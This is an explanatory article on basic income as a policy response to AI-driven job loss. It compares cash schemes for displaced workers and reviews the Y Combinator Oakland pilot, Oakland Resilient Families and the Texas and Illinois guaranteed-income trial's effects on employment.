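# Basic income pilots as a response to job loss from AI

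## What a basic income is and how it is meant to soften job loss

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a population, with no means test and no requirement to work or be willing to work. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international charity, also specifies in its *About basic income* that the money goes to individuals rather than households. BIEN leaves the amount and the source of funding open. Payments of $100 and $3,000 a month would both meet its definition, so nobody can judge what a basic income would do for people who lose their jobs without knowing the amount.

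Basic income is an old idea. Thomas Paine proposed a lump sum for every citizen at adulthood in 1797, and the Belgian socialist Joseph Charlier proposed a regular "territorial dividend" in 1848. In the 1960s Martin Luther King Jr. and the free-market economist Milton Friedman both backed versions of it. American interest then faded until about 2016. According to the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?*, fear that automation would put people out of work was the main reason it revived. That year the startup incubator Y Combinator began work on a test in Oakland, California. Its president, Sam Altman, expected that the country would need some kind of national payment as technology eliminated jobs. Cities and charities followed with dozens of pilots. By November 2026, according to Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security* (2026), German Chancellor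 Friedrich Merz thought the question deserved serious consideration, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had suggested that an unconditional payment could help cushion the disruption from AI.

### Five schemes and one lost job

Several other schemes also give cash to people who lose work, and public debate often mixes them up. To see how they differ, suppose a worker earning $40,000 a year loses the job to automation, spends a year without work and then finds one that pays $25,000. The two salaries come from an example that Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, gave in Jennifer Ludden's 2024 NPR story, *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, and the year without work is added here.

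A UBI of $1,000 a month, the amount Andrew Yang proposed for every American adult in his 2020 presidential campaign, would give the worker $12,000 a year. The payment would be the same alongside the $40,000 salary, during the year with no salary, and alongside the $25,000. The worker would not have to file a claim, but would also get no extra help when their income collapses.

A guaranteed income is the same kind of payment, but it goes only to a selected group, usually people on low incomes, though some programmes use other criteria such as single parenthood. Almost all the pilots pay a guaranteed income rather than a UBI, even if their publicity calls it a UBI. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), for example, used the word "universal" for programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area that gave participants about $1,300 a month for one year. The worker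 gets $12,000 a year from a guaranteed income of $1,000 a month if the programme covers their home town, their income is below its threshold and, in a pilot, they are randomly selected, and nothing otherwise.

Under a negative income tax, the payment shrinks as the recipient's earnings rise. The Canadian province of Ontario used a formula of this type in a pilot. According to an explainer from the London School of Economics (LSE), a single person could receive up to $16,989 a year, minus half of their earnings. Treating these amounts as US dollars, a person with no earnings would receive the full $16,989, and a person earning $25,000 would receive $4,489 ($16,989 minus $12,500). A person earning $40,000 would receive nothing, because half of that salary exceeds the maximum. According to the explainer, this is not a basic income, because Ontario set a joint rate for couples and cut the payment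 as earnings rose.

A negative income tax and a UBI can leave people with the same income. If everyone received $16,989 and paid 50% tax on all earnings, a worker earning $25,000 would end up with $29,489, the same as under Ontario's formula. The practical difference is timing, because a UBI is paid before anyone knows what the recipient earns, whereas the office that runs a negative income tax must learn of a layoff before it can raise the payment. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that used an automated method to compare 24 labour, welfare and tax measures, nevertheless recommends a negative income tax as the anchor of a phased response to AI.

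The United States already has unemployment insurance, which usually pays about half of the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The worker who earned $40,000 would get $10,000 over those six months, unless the state's cap is lower, and nothing for the remaining six months or after taking the $25,000 job. Lawmakers could enlarge this programme faster than they could build a new one, and nobody has to decide whether AI caused a particular layoff. But it leaves out many gig and informal workers, and somebody whose whole occupation has shrunk may need more than six months to retrain and find other work. Longer benefits would help with that, but they would also slow the job search, since unemployed people look harder for work as their benefits near an end. The economist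 Ioana Marinescu told Fortune (2026) that eligibility also depends on a record of previous employment, which is a problem for people with short work histories.

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a new job at a lower wage. The American version was part of a programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. It paid workers aged 50 or older half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. It does not cover jobs lost after June 2022. Half of the $15,000 gap would give the worker $7,500 in the first year of the new job, and nothing in the year without a job. Strain proposes that the government pay the whole $15,000, but only if the worker takes the job.

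There is decent evidence for wage insurance. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers on either side of the age limit for eligibility. They found that eligibility raised employment in the short run and total earnings in the long run, largely because people went back to work sooner. On the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, they named AI as a reason to consider the policy more widely. Their evidence comes from older workers who could still find other jobs, so it offers little guidance for an economy with permanently fewer jobs.

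On these assumptions the worker would receive:

| Scheme | While earning $40,000 | In a year without work | While earning $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI of $1,000 a month | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Guaranteed income of $1,000 a month | $12,000 if selected, otherwise $0 | $12,000 if selected, otherwise $0 | $12,000 if selected, otherwise $0 |
| Negative income tax (Ontario's formula) | $0 | $16,989 | $4,489 |
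| Unemployment insurance | $0 | $10,000, all in the first 26 weeks | $0 |
| Wage insurance (half the gap) | $0 | $0 | $7,500 in the first year |

A government could make any of these schemes more or less generous, so the pattern along each row matters more than the totals. That pattern also explains why some proposals assign different schemes to different levels of unemployment. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists wage insurance and training grants for unemployment of about 5% and expanded unemployment insurance for about 10%. It lists basic income only for unprecedented unemployment, along with public wealth funds (which hold shares and other assets for the public) and other ways of sharing ownership.

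### The argument for a buffer

The case for basic income as a response to AI has four steps:

1. AI removes paid work faster than new work appears.
2. Wages therefore stop supplying an income to many households.
3. The economy's output still grows.
4. So income should reach people by some route other than a wage.

People disagree most about whether the work will disappear. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) describes two camps. One regards AI as a normal technology that gradually moves labour from old tasks to new ones, and the other expects it to hollow out the working class within a decade. History supports the first view. Strain and Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder who campaigns for guaranteed income, both told Ludden in 2024 that new technology creates new kinds of jobs over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the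 AI Exponential*, an essay that shares its title with the company's framework, that this pattern might break because AI may substitute for human thinking more generally than any earlier machine did, and may spread faster. If that is right, software could do most of the new jobs as well as the old ones.

A weaker version of the claim does not assume a net loss of jobs. Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, has said that AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years while a similar number appear. As Mureithi points out, the people who lose the old jobs may not have the skills for the new ones. This hardship is real but temporary for each worker, and unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training address it at least as well as a permanent payment to everybody.

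Households that live on wages lose their income when they lose their work. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, recalls how an American union federation made this point 75 years ago, in the voice of a man who had lost his job to a marvellous new machine: "But what am I supposed to use for money?" Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, summarises the futurist Martin Ford's broader point that jobs give consumers their purchasing power. If jobs stop doing that, businesses lose their customers as well, and something else has to keep up demand.

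If AI destroyed jobs and output fell, a basic income would have to come out of a shrinking total. Dynan and colleagues worked through a case for the United States in which jobs are lost but output grows. In their most severe scenario, the unemployment rate ends up 2 percentage points higher and the share of people in the labour force 4 points lower, yet the economy is about 9% larger after one decade and 35% larger after three than it would be without AI. All of the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. These figures are assumptions, and they attach no probability to them. Other economists reason from the same premise. In slides on the Bank of England's website, Anton Korinek argues that if labour loses its value, the gains will go mainly to the owners of capital, and concludes that social insurance should no longer depend on work. In an essay for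 the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho add that inequality could rise steeply even if many well-paid jobs survive.

One objection to replacing lost wages with cash is that people may also need work itself. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Of the respondents, 39% preferred a guaranteed public job for anyone who wants one, and 31% preferred a universal monthly payment. 67% thought a world without traditional jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. In an experiment in a refugee camp, employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to go on working for a time without pay. The effect is probably smaller elsewhere, because people in a refugee camp have little else to do.

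Others want people to own part of the AI economy. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough and now favours public wealth funds or a share of computing power for every citizen. Mureithi supports basic income but is wary of the technology leaders who promote it, because a monthly cheque could persuade the public to accept disruption while ownership stays with a few people.

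### What a pilot can test

In a pilot, researchers give some people money and track how they spend and save, how much they work, and how their health and family life change. This tests only one part of the argument, the claim that regular cash can do some of what a wage did. A pilot cannot show whether AI will remove jobs, because participants live in the labour market of the time. It also cannot show whether a government could raise the money, because a donor or a city budget pays and nobody in the study faces the taxes that a national scheme would need.

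Most of the controversy has been about whether recipients work less, and predictions conflict. One prediction is that they will, because of the income effect, which is the change in how much people work when they have more money but the reward for an extra hour of work stays the same. Someone on $20 an hour who starts to receive $1,000 a month still earns $20 for the next hour, but needs that hour less. One father in the Texas and Illinois experiment, a restaurant worker, told researchers that he had immediately asked his boss for shorter hours so that he could be with his four-year-old son.

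A negative income tax discourages work further. If the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, an hour of work at $20 brings in only $10. A tax on wages to pay for a UBI would have a similar effect. Pilots that pay a flat sum don't include these reductions in take-home pay, so their results may understate how much either scheme would reduce work.

The opposing idea is that cash removes barriers to work. In Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It*, Sara Kimberlin of the Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality gives the examples of a car repair and child care, which can determine whether a person gets to a job at all. Ludden describes a participant who had finished beauty school but could not afford the licence to practise. Both mechanisms can operate in the same group, so an average change near zero could mean either that the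 money altered nothing or that some people cut their hours while others found jobs.

This dispute matters less if the buffer argument is right. Dynan and colleagues write that when jobs are permanently scarce, policymakers may not mind much if some people choose to work less. By the same logic, repairing a car does little to help someone find work when nobody is hiring.

### How a randomised trial works

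The better pilots are randomised controlled trials. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to a treatment group, which gets the full payment, or a control group, which gets little or nothing. Random assignment means the two groups start out alike on average, both in things researchers can measure, such as income, and in things they can't, such as ambition. Any later difference between the groups is then the effect of the money, apart from random variation.

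The Texas and Illinois experiment, which paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month, shows why a control group matters. Payments began in 2020, when the pandemic had pushed unemployment very high. Over the next three years many people in both groups found jobs, but employment rose less among those who received $1,000. Without the control group, the cash would have appeared to raise employment.

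Trials usually report such gaps in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 60% of the control group and 56% of the treatment group have jobs, the gap is 4 percentage points. The treatment group's employment rate is also nearly 7% lower than the control group's, since 4 is about 7% of 60. News reports often confuse the two measures.

Chance alone can produce a gap in employment between people who get the payments and people who don't. If the money had no effect and 60% of people worked either way, a single survey of 1,000 paid people and 2,000 others would still show a difference of 3 percentage points or more about one time in nine. Researchers therefore publish a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. They narrow it by surveying people repeatedly and adjusting for what participants earned before the payments began.

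Attrition, the share of participants who drop out of the data before a study ends, can distort results more than chance does because it can bias them in one direction. Suppose 60 of 100 recipients have jobs, and 10 of those 60 become too busy to answer the survey. The researchers then see 50 workers among 90 people, or 56%, and record a fall in employment that never happened. Attrition does little harm to the comparison if it is the same size and kind in both groups. It becomes a problem when people in the control group, who gain less from staying in touch, leave at a different rate or for different reasons.

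Even a trial without these faults misses the changes in prices, wages and hiring that appear only when a whole community is paid. A thousand recipients spread over two states cannot push up rents or fill the shops. If everyone in a town received $1,000 a month, landlords might charge more, employers might have to raise wages to attract staff, and businesses might hire to meet the extra demand. In Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly is running a 12-year basic income experiment, the economist Tavneet Suri has seen people leave low-wage jobs to start businesses. In Community Jameel's *AI is coming for our jobs!*, Suri says these firms are doing well "because there's money around". Researchers can measure this effect only by paying whole villages and comparing them with villages that receive nothing.

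## The Y Combinator study in Oakland

On 27 January 2016 Sam Altman advertised a five-year, full-time research job on basic income at YC Research, Y Combinator's non-profit arm. In the blog post advertising it, *Basic Income* (2016), he proposed to give a group of people in the United States enough money to live on for five years. He wanted to know whether they would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received. He left out the effect on the cost of living, which he thought important but beyond the study's scope.

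Altman admitted that his team were far from experts in this kind of research, and one of his suggestions showed it. Besides choosing people at random, he was interested in choosing driven, talented people from poor backgrounds. Without an equally talented control group, the study could not have separated the effect of the money from the effect of their talent. Later versions of the study dropped this idea.

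More than 1,000 people applied. Altman hired Elizabeth Rhodes, who had just finished a doctorate in social work and political science and had studied health care and education in the slums of Nairobi. On 31 May, Altman, Rhodes and Matt Krisiloff of YC Research announced her appointment in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016), along with plans to start with a short pilot in Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco.

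### Automation as both problem and remedy

Altman wanted to start early because he was fairly confident that a national scheme would come. He also expected the technology that eliminated jobs to create "massive new wealth". In the May post, the three wrote that basic income looked hard to afford in 2016, but that a world in which technology had replaced existing jobs should also have abundant resources and a much lower cost of living. They saw the payment as a floor, and people could earn as much as they liked on top of it.

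On this view, automation causes the problem and also supplies the money to solve it. The second claim is less certain than the first. A government gets a share of the extra output only if it taxes or owns some of it, and the three conceded that they did not yet know how to pay for a basic income. The new wealth could also arrive some years after the layoffs. The cost of living for poor households falls only if technology makes the things they buy cheaper, and it may not lower rents.

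### What the pilot could and could not do

The announcement described the pilot as practice for a larger study. The team wanted to work out how to pay people, collect data and choose a sample at random. Recipients would be paid until the pilot ended, whether they worked, didn't work or moved to another country.

Rhodes was blunter about the pilot in a June interview with Kate Knibbs for The Ringer's *Can a Bay Area Startup Incubator Reinvent Income?* "We're not going to be able to answer any research questions with it," she said. The team planned to pay fewer than 100 people between $1,000 and $2,000 a month for six months to a year. Rhodes accepted the objection that nobody can safely quit a job for payments that stop so soon. The team also expected to keep changing the design, including the amount, as it learned what worked, so none of the pilot's data would go into the main study.

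The sample size alone would have kept the pilot from showing whether a basic income affected employment. Rhodes expected to have at least 30 people with an income and 30 without. If 60% of people worked whether or not they got the money, two groups of 30 would still differ by four or more workers, a gap of at least 13 percentage points, by chance about one time in three.

A small pilot could still answer practical questions. Rhodes wanted to learn whether the amount covered basic needs, and whether friends and relatives would press recipients for loans, which might happen less if everybody in the city got the money. She planned to approach a random sample rather than take applications, because people who apply differ from people who don't. Participants could sign a waiver that let researchers look up their employment records. The team's 2017 research proposal, quoted in The Billfold's *Y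 Combinator Is Expanding Its Basic Income Project* (2017), also lists the problem of limiting dropout from the control group.

The team chose Oakland partly because they lived nearby, and partly for its diversity and its mix of concentrated wealth and inequality. Rhodes told Knibbs that the city might show on a small scale what would happen elsewhere as technology put people out of work and enriched those who created it. She added that the pilot would have to pay more there than in other places because housing was so expensive. The need for higher payments fits poorly with the abundance argument of a few weeks earlier, since the Bay Area already had more technology wealth than almost anywhere, and its poorer residents needed a larger basic income as a result.

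The team also chose Oakland hastily, about a week before the announcement, and had not spoken to any member of the city council. Mayor Libby Schaaf and the local member of Congress, Barbara Lee, nevertheless supported the idea, according to Inverse, while the tenants' rights group Causa Justa was among those who doubted it. CNNMoney's *Why some Oakland residents won't have to worry about rent* (2016) reported that hundreds of people had emailed Y Combinator to express interest in the payments.

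### How many people received money

YC Research appears never to have published an account of who it paid. In February 2017, Krisiloff asked reporters to wait a couple of months for the design of the main study (*Hiring for Basic Income*, 2017). Seung Lee of the San Francisco Examiner had already requested Oakland's correspondence with Y Combinator under California's public records law. The thread of his request, *City of Oakland and Y Combinator Basic Income Experiment* (Lee, 2016), shows that the city released two documents after many reminders. In April 2017 he complained in print that he could not find out who the "100 families" were, how Y Combinator had selected them or how they were doing.

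Later accounts disagree about almost everything:

- The Billfold, which relied on Lee's article, reported in September 2017 that 100 families had received about $1,500 a month.
- Business Insider's *One of the biggest VCs in Silicon Valley* described a pilot that began in October 2016 and gave between $1,000 and $2,000 to "a handful of recipients".
- BIEN's *After delay, Y Combinator Research presses on with basic income study* (2018) dated the start to September 2016 and reported that the pilot was meant to enrol about 100 people but included fewer than ten.
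- Futurism's *Y Combinator's Basic Income Experiment Is off to a Slow Start* gave the number as "a few dozen", at $1,500 to $2,000 a month for one year.

The last two accounts both cite the same article, which Nitasha Tiku wrote for WIRED in August 2018, so they cannot settle the matter. The figure of 100 is probably the original plan, which reporters repeated when nobody would correct them. "Fewer than ten" has some independent support, because Business Insider's "handful" came before the WIRED article. But Business Insider also wrote that the follow-up study would have about 100 recipients, when the plan was 1,000, so its numbers may be unreliable. One can say with confidence only that the pilot fell short of its target and paid between a handful and a few dozen people $1,000 to $2,000 a month. The pilot plausibly lasted about a year, since BIEN's *Y Combinator releases proposal for expanded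 study of basic income* (2017) reported in October that it was over.

YC Research does not seem to have published any findings from Oakland. BIEN stressed at the time that the project "was not itself an experiment" and had never aimed to analyse the effects of the cash. The project is therefore not evidence that basic income works or that it fails.

### From Oakland to two states

By June 2017 the plan had grown beyond the Bay Area. In slides titled *Basic Income Project*, Rhodes (2017) called Oakland a "small pre-pilot" and outlined a trial of 2,000 to 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in two states. The treatment group would get $1,000 a month, most of them for three years and a few for five. Researchers would track work, spending, sleep, stress hormones, voting, arrests and children's care. In September, YC Research published its draft *Basic Income Research Proposal* (Rhodes, 2017) and asked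 for comments. The draft set the treatment group at 1,000 people receiving $1,000 a month and the control group at 2,000 people receiving $50 a month.

BIEN noted that the researchers did not claim to be testing a universal basic income. They limited the sample to people with incomes below the area median because an extra $1,000 a month would change little for better-off people, and because under most national plans those people would pay the money back in tax anyway. The researchers also considered paying everyone in one place, which could have revealed effects on local prices and jobs, but they could not afford a large enough sample.

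The redesign weakened the link to automation. Rhodes's slides list changes in the labour market first among the reasons for the study, but the trial selected people by age and income and did not require them to have lost a job or to work in an occupation threatened by automation. It could measure what $1,000 a month does for young adults on low incomes. A 45-year-old office worker whose job has disappeared is in a different position, with a larger fall in income and perhaps a mortgage.

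The team hoped to begin in early 2018 and missed that date by more than two years. Some of the delay came from welfare rules. Programmes for people on low incomes cut or end their help when a household's income rises, and the payments would count as income unless officials agreed otherwise. If the $1,000 payment ended all the aid of a parent who received $600 a month for food and housing, the parent would gain only $400 and might be worse off once the study finished and they had to reapply. The researchers would also be measuring the effect of $400 while believing it was $1,000. BIEN reported that protecting participants' benefits slowed the pilot in Oakland, and YC Research had to negotiate with state and local governments again for the main study. Lawmakers creating a national basic income would also have to decide which existing benefits it replaced.

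Ethics review also took time. Watterson (2018), in *Y Combinator Hits Bumps along the Way to Testing Universal Basic Income*, reported that review boards at both Stanford and the University of Michigan had to approve the study. "It's harder to give away money than you might think," Rhodes told WIRED, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Y Combinator Plans to Start Doling Out $60 Million Next Year*. In an email to Schaaf, she called the pilot's slow pace frustrating for funders but good for the research.

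The other obstacle was money. By August 2018 the study had a title, "Making Ends Meet", and an estimated cost of $60 million, of which about $45 million would go to participants. Three years of payments to both groups come to $39.6 million, and the plan to pay some people for five years would account for most or all of the rest of the $45 million. Y Combinator had funded the pilot through YC Research, but Rhodes was now asking foundations, local philanthropists and individuals for the larger sum, and the team would not start until it had the money. BIEN saw an advantage in private funding, because a new government had just cancelled Ontario's trial and Finland had refused to extend its own. Private funding did protect the American study from elections, but finding donors took a long time.

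The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center joined in April 2018 to help run the study. Its parent institute's *Basic Income Study* describes the recruitment plan. YC Research would pick counties and neighbourhoods in two states, post invitations to a sample of addresses, and ask households to fill in an online form. Interviewers would then visit about 3,500 eligible households and complete a first survey with about 3,000 people before the larger payments were randomly assigned. Rhodes had originally wanted to avoid applications, and this plan was a compromise because the addresses were sampled but only people who replied could take part.

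Altman was president of Y Combinator until 2019 and is now chief executive of OpenAI. YC Research changed its name to OpenResearch in 2020 and is independent of Y Combinator, though Altman and Rhodes both sit on its board. Its outside advisers have included Michael Strain, who prefers wage insurance to basic income, and Tavneet Suri, who studies the long experiment in Kenya. The project became the Texas and Illinois experiment, whose first payments went out in November 2020, almost five years after Altman's advertisement.

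### Oakland Resilient Families

Oakland had its own full cash experiment, which is easy to mistake for Y Combinator's. In 2021 Schaaf announced Oakland Resilient Families, a guaranteed income for parents. Philanthropic donors paid for it, and the city worked with the Oakland non-profit UpTogether and with Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, a coalition that has supported more than 50 pilots. The programme chose 600 households by lottery in two phases, according to the City of Oakland's *600 Families in Oakland Now Receiving $500 Per Month*. Every family had a child at home and an income at or below 138% of the federal poverty line. Each received $500 a month for 18 months, or $9,000.

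Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania compared 300 of these families with a control group of 360 that got no monthly payment. The households had about four people and average incomes of roughly $16,000 to $17,000 (Flynn, Tandon and colleagues, 2025, *The American Guaranteed Income Studies*). Most of the participating parents were single, and 84% were women. The researchers surveyed both groups before the payments, every six months while they lasted, and six months after they stopped. They also interviewed 37 people at length.

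The payments made income steadier. Six months in, the researchers' measure of month-to-month swings in income was 24% for recipients and 31% for the control group. The gap was 5 percentage points at the end of the programme. Six months later it was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. Annual income did not differ significantly between the groups at any stage. Recipients did not build up savings, and at the last survey 85% had less than $200, almost the same share as at the start. Psychological distress was lower among recipients after a year, but that difference was also no longer statistically significant at the next survey.

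Flynn and colleagues report that the payments reduced the share of income that the median family spent on housing by between 6 and 7 percentage points, but the same gap existed before anybody received money. At the first survey the median recipient family spent 62% of its income on housing and the median control family 69%. After 18 months the figures were 58% and 65%. Both had fallen by 4 points, so the payments explain almost none of the difference. Chance can leave two groups unequal at the start even in a randomised sample of 660 people. The effect on homelessness is more plausible but rests on few cases. After six months about 7 recipients and 16 members of the control group had spent the previous night in a shelter, in a car or on the street. By the end of the payments the rates were the same.

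The result that supporters are most likely to quote is the rise in full-time work:

| Share of each group (recipients / control) | Before payments | 18 months, as payments ended | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time job | 15% / 14% | 23% / 18% | 26% / 18% |
| Part-time or seasonal job | 16% / 19% | 15% / 12% | 13% / 16% |
| Self-employed or business owner | 5% / 7% | 8% / 9% | 12% / 11% |
| Gig work | 3% / 3% | 8% / 9% | 6% / 12% |
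| Any of these | 39% / 43% | 54% / 48% | 57% / 57% |
| Out of work and looking | 27% / 22% | 12% / 16% | 14% / 11% |

The evaluation does not include a total for all paid work. At the last survey, the same share of both groups was working. Recipients were more often in full-time jobs and less often doing gig work, which may well be an improvement, but the money did not bring more people into work. The totals also varied between surveys. Recipients were 7 points behind the control group after 12 months and 6 points ahead six months later. The researchers write that there were no statistically significant differences between the groups at any survey, but their table marks one at 18 months. The evidence for a shift to full-time work is only suggestive.

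One interview shows how such a shift could happen. Nina, a janitor with three children, worked full time and drove for delivery apps on nights and weekends. She estimated that earning $500 from a single app could take six days. The payment let her drive less and see more of her children, so she worked fewer hours overall but kept her main job.

Other features of the programme limit what it can show. More than 11,000 people applied, many of them after emails to UpTogether's existing clients, so the results apply to parents who sought help. The researchers filled gaps in the surveys with statistical estimates, which are reliable only if people who skipped a question resemble those who answered it. The payments were also small next to other changes in people's incomes. When the government ended its pandemic increase in food stamps in early 2023, one mother in the control group saw hers fall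 from $939 a month to $253, a larger cut than the $500 that recipients were getting.

Few pilots provide much evidence about people who have just lost a job, but some of the Oakland interviews do. Starr, a mother of two who worked in schools, lost her job in the pandemic, and then somebody stole 15 of her unemployment insurance cheques, worth more than $20,000. Her first $500 payment arrived in time to stop the utility company from cutting her off. Savannah, who could not find work during the programme, told interviewers that the money would have been extra income if she had a job, but without one she needed it to live on. A full-time job at Oakland's $16 minimum wage pays about $2,770 a month before tax, so the payment replaced less than a fifth of that.

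## How the Texas and Illinois experiment worked and what it did to employment

From November 2020 to October 2023, the Texas and Illinois experiment paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The $1,000 payments were twice as large as those from Oakland Resilient Families and lasted twice as long. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked and earned somewhat less than the control group and did not end up in better jobs. Since the paper first appeared, they have revised their estimate of the fall in employment from 2.0 to 4.1 percentage points.

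### Who took part

Two non-profit organisations made the payments, one in ten counties of north central Texas, including the Dallas area, and the other in nine counties of northern Illinois, including Chicago. People could join if they were aged 21 to 40 and their household income in 2019 was no more than three times the federal poverty line. The organisations turned away households in which anybody received federal disability benefits, and most people in subsidised housing, because the extra money could have made them lose that help.

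Protecting everybody else's benefits took a change in the law. In Illinois, members of the research team worked with the non-profits and state representatives to pass a bill, SB 1735, that kept the payments from affecting food stamps, cash welfare, child care assistance, energy assistance or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Texas fully protected only Medicaid and energy assistance. For food stamps and cash welfare, officials there ignored the first $300 of the payments each quarter and counted the rest as income, so some Texans may have temporarily lost food stamps. Across both states, recipients got about $240 a year less in benefits than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

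The organisations recruited 87% of the participants by post. Their letters offered "$50 or more" a month, so the larger payment was not why people responded. They picked addresses from a commercial database, sent about two-thirds of the letters to people who looked eligible, and sent the rest without targeting in case the database was wrong. A further 12% of participants came through an app for checking food stamp balances, and 1% through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In total, 14,573 eligible people filled in the online form.

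The researchers then made two random draws. The first picked the study's 3,000 participants from the eligible applicants, with quotas for race and income that kept about three-quarters of the sample below twice the poverty line. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center enrolled them between October 2019 and October 2020, and everybody received $50 a month from the day they joined. The researchers expected people to lose interest mostly in the first few months, and delaying the larger payments let them see who had done so before those payments began.

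The second draw gave each person a one-in-three chance of $1,000 a month. The researchers accepted only a draw that made the two groups similar on a long list of characteristics, and they kept the few participants who knew each other in the same group. The average participant was 30 years old and had a household income of $29,900, which $1,000 a month raised by about 40%. Just over two-thirds were women, 57% had children at home, 20% had a bachelor's degree and 58% had a job.

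### How the researchers measured work

One of the experiment's three kinds of evidence about work was the wage records that employers in both states file every quarter with the agency that runs unemployment insurance. These records don't depend on participants' memory or willingness to answer questions, but they miss many contractors and gig workers. About 87.5% of participants agreed to let the researchers look up their records, but many of them did not give a full Social Security number, and the researchers obtained records for 1,907 of the 3,000.

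Interviewers from Michigan also surveyed the participants about 18 months and 30 months after the payments began, and reached 97% and 96% of them. Response rates in the two groups differed by less than 2 points in the first round and about 3 points in the second, so attrition can have biased the results only slightly. The $50 a month for the control group and the $10 for each short monthly survey probably helped keep response rates high. The interviewers held the last round several months before the payments stopped so that the answers would not reflect people's preparations for losing the money.

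The third kind of evidence came from a phone app in which participants recorded, in 15-minute blocks, everything they did on one random weekday and one random weekend day in most months.

Vivalt and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance. They gave the 30-month interviews more than twice the weight of the 18-month ones, so the results mostly describe 2022 and 2023, after the worst of the pandemic. They also corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, because even if a payment has no effect, about five of every 100 outcomes tested can be expected to look statistically significant by chance. Several of the findings that get the most attention are no longer statistically significant after this correction.

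### Less work and lower earnings

The researchers' preferred measure of employment combines wage records with survey answers from people who refused access to their records. It leaves out people who agreed but could not be matched to their records, so it covers 2,275 participants, about three-quarters of the total. On this measure, 63% of the control group had a job, and recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have one (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 7 points).

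Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,800 a year, or 5%, lower than the control group's. According to the surveys, they worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, from an average of 30 hours that counts people without jobs as zero. The phone diaries showed a reduction of 1.4 hours.

Vivalt and colleagues conclude that most of the average cut of 1.3 hours a week came from people who had no job at all, not from workers shortening their hours. If four people in every hundred have no job but would otherwise have worked 36 hours a week, the average falls by 1.4 hours, which is about the whole effect. They also conclude that the response mainly involved main jobs rather than second ones. Many low-paid workers have little say over their hours, unlike the restaurant worker who got shorter hours to be with his son. When the study began, 44% of the participants who had jobs wanted to work either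 more or less than they did.

Employment rose in both groups, so few recipients can have left work permanently. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, it rose from 58% at enrolment to 72% by the end among recipients, and from 59% to 74% in the control group. Some of the gap is probably due to recipients who took longer to start a job.

Recipients and their partners together worked 2.5 fewer hours a week, and partners accounted for about half of the fall. Only a third of participants lived with a partner at the start, which suggests that the couples who responded changed their hours by more than the averages imply. But the researchers had not planned this test in advance, and the result is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

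Household income other than the payments fell by about 28 cents for every dollar paid. The treatment group got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year, and its household income excluding the payments fell by about $3,200. The $3,200 is partly a judgement. When interviewers asked for a single figure for household income, recipients' answers were $4,300 lower than the control group's, or 38 cents per dollar. Vivalt and colleagues scaled this down because a similar question about the participant's own income had produced a larger fall than their more detailed data did. Households were still better off by 62 to 72 cents per dollar, depending on which estimate is used.

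The effects grew with time. In the wage records, recipients earned about $400 a year less than the control group around the 18-month interviews and $2,700 less around the 30-month ones. Towards the end, recipients looked for work more and the gap began to narrow, so its earlier growth may not mean that people were drifting away from work, the outcome critics of basic income fear most. In the months after the payments stopped, the gap was smaller again and no longer statistically significant, but it was still fairly large, so there may have been some lasting effect.

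The employment estimates also varied between groups. In the surveys, recipients under 30 were about 5 points less likely to have a job than the control group, while those aged 30 and over were no less likely. Recipients without a bachelor's degree were 4 points less likely to have a job, while those with one were no less likely. The gap was about 4 points in Texas and 1 point in Illinois. None of these subgroup results is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so they are tentative.

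The researchers randomly varied how many reminder letters each address received. Among people recruited by post, those who had received one or two letters cut their work by about 1.8 hours a week. Those who had received three or more, a group that includes more people who were reluctant to join, seemed not to cut it at all. If that is right, a trial full of keen volunteers overstates how much a payment to everybody would reduce work, but the second group is small and its result is very uncertain.

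### Where the time went

In 2016, Altman wondered whether people with a guaranteed income would play video games or create new things. The closest evidence on this question comes from the phone diaries. Leisure, with friends or alone, took up the largest share of the time recipients gained, followed by travel other than commuting and a miscellaneous category. These estimates are much less certain than the fall in paid work, because the increases in leisure are not statistically significant after correction. But the researchers can rule out all but small changes in the time people spent on child care, exercise, job hunting or improving their skills.

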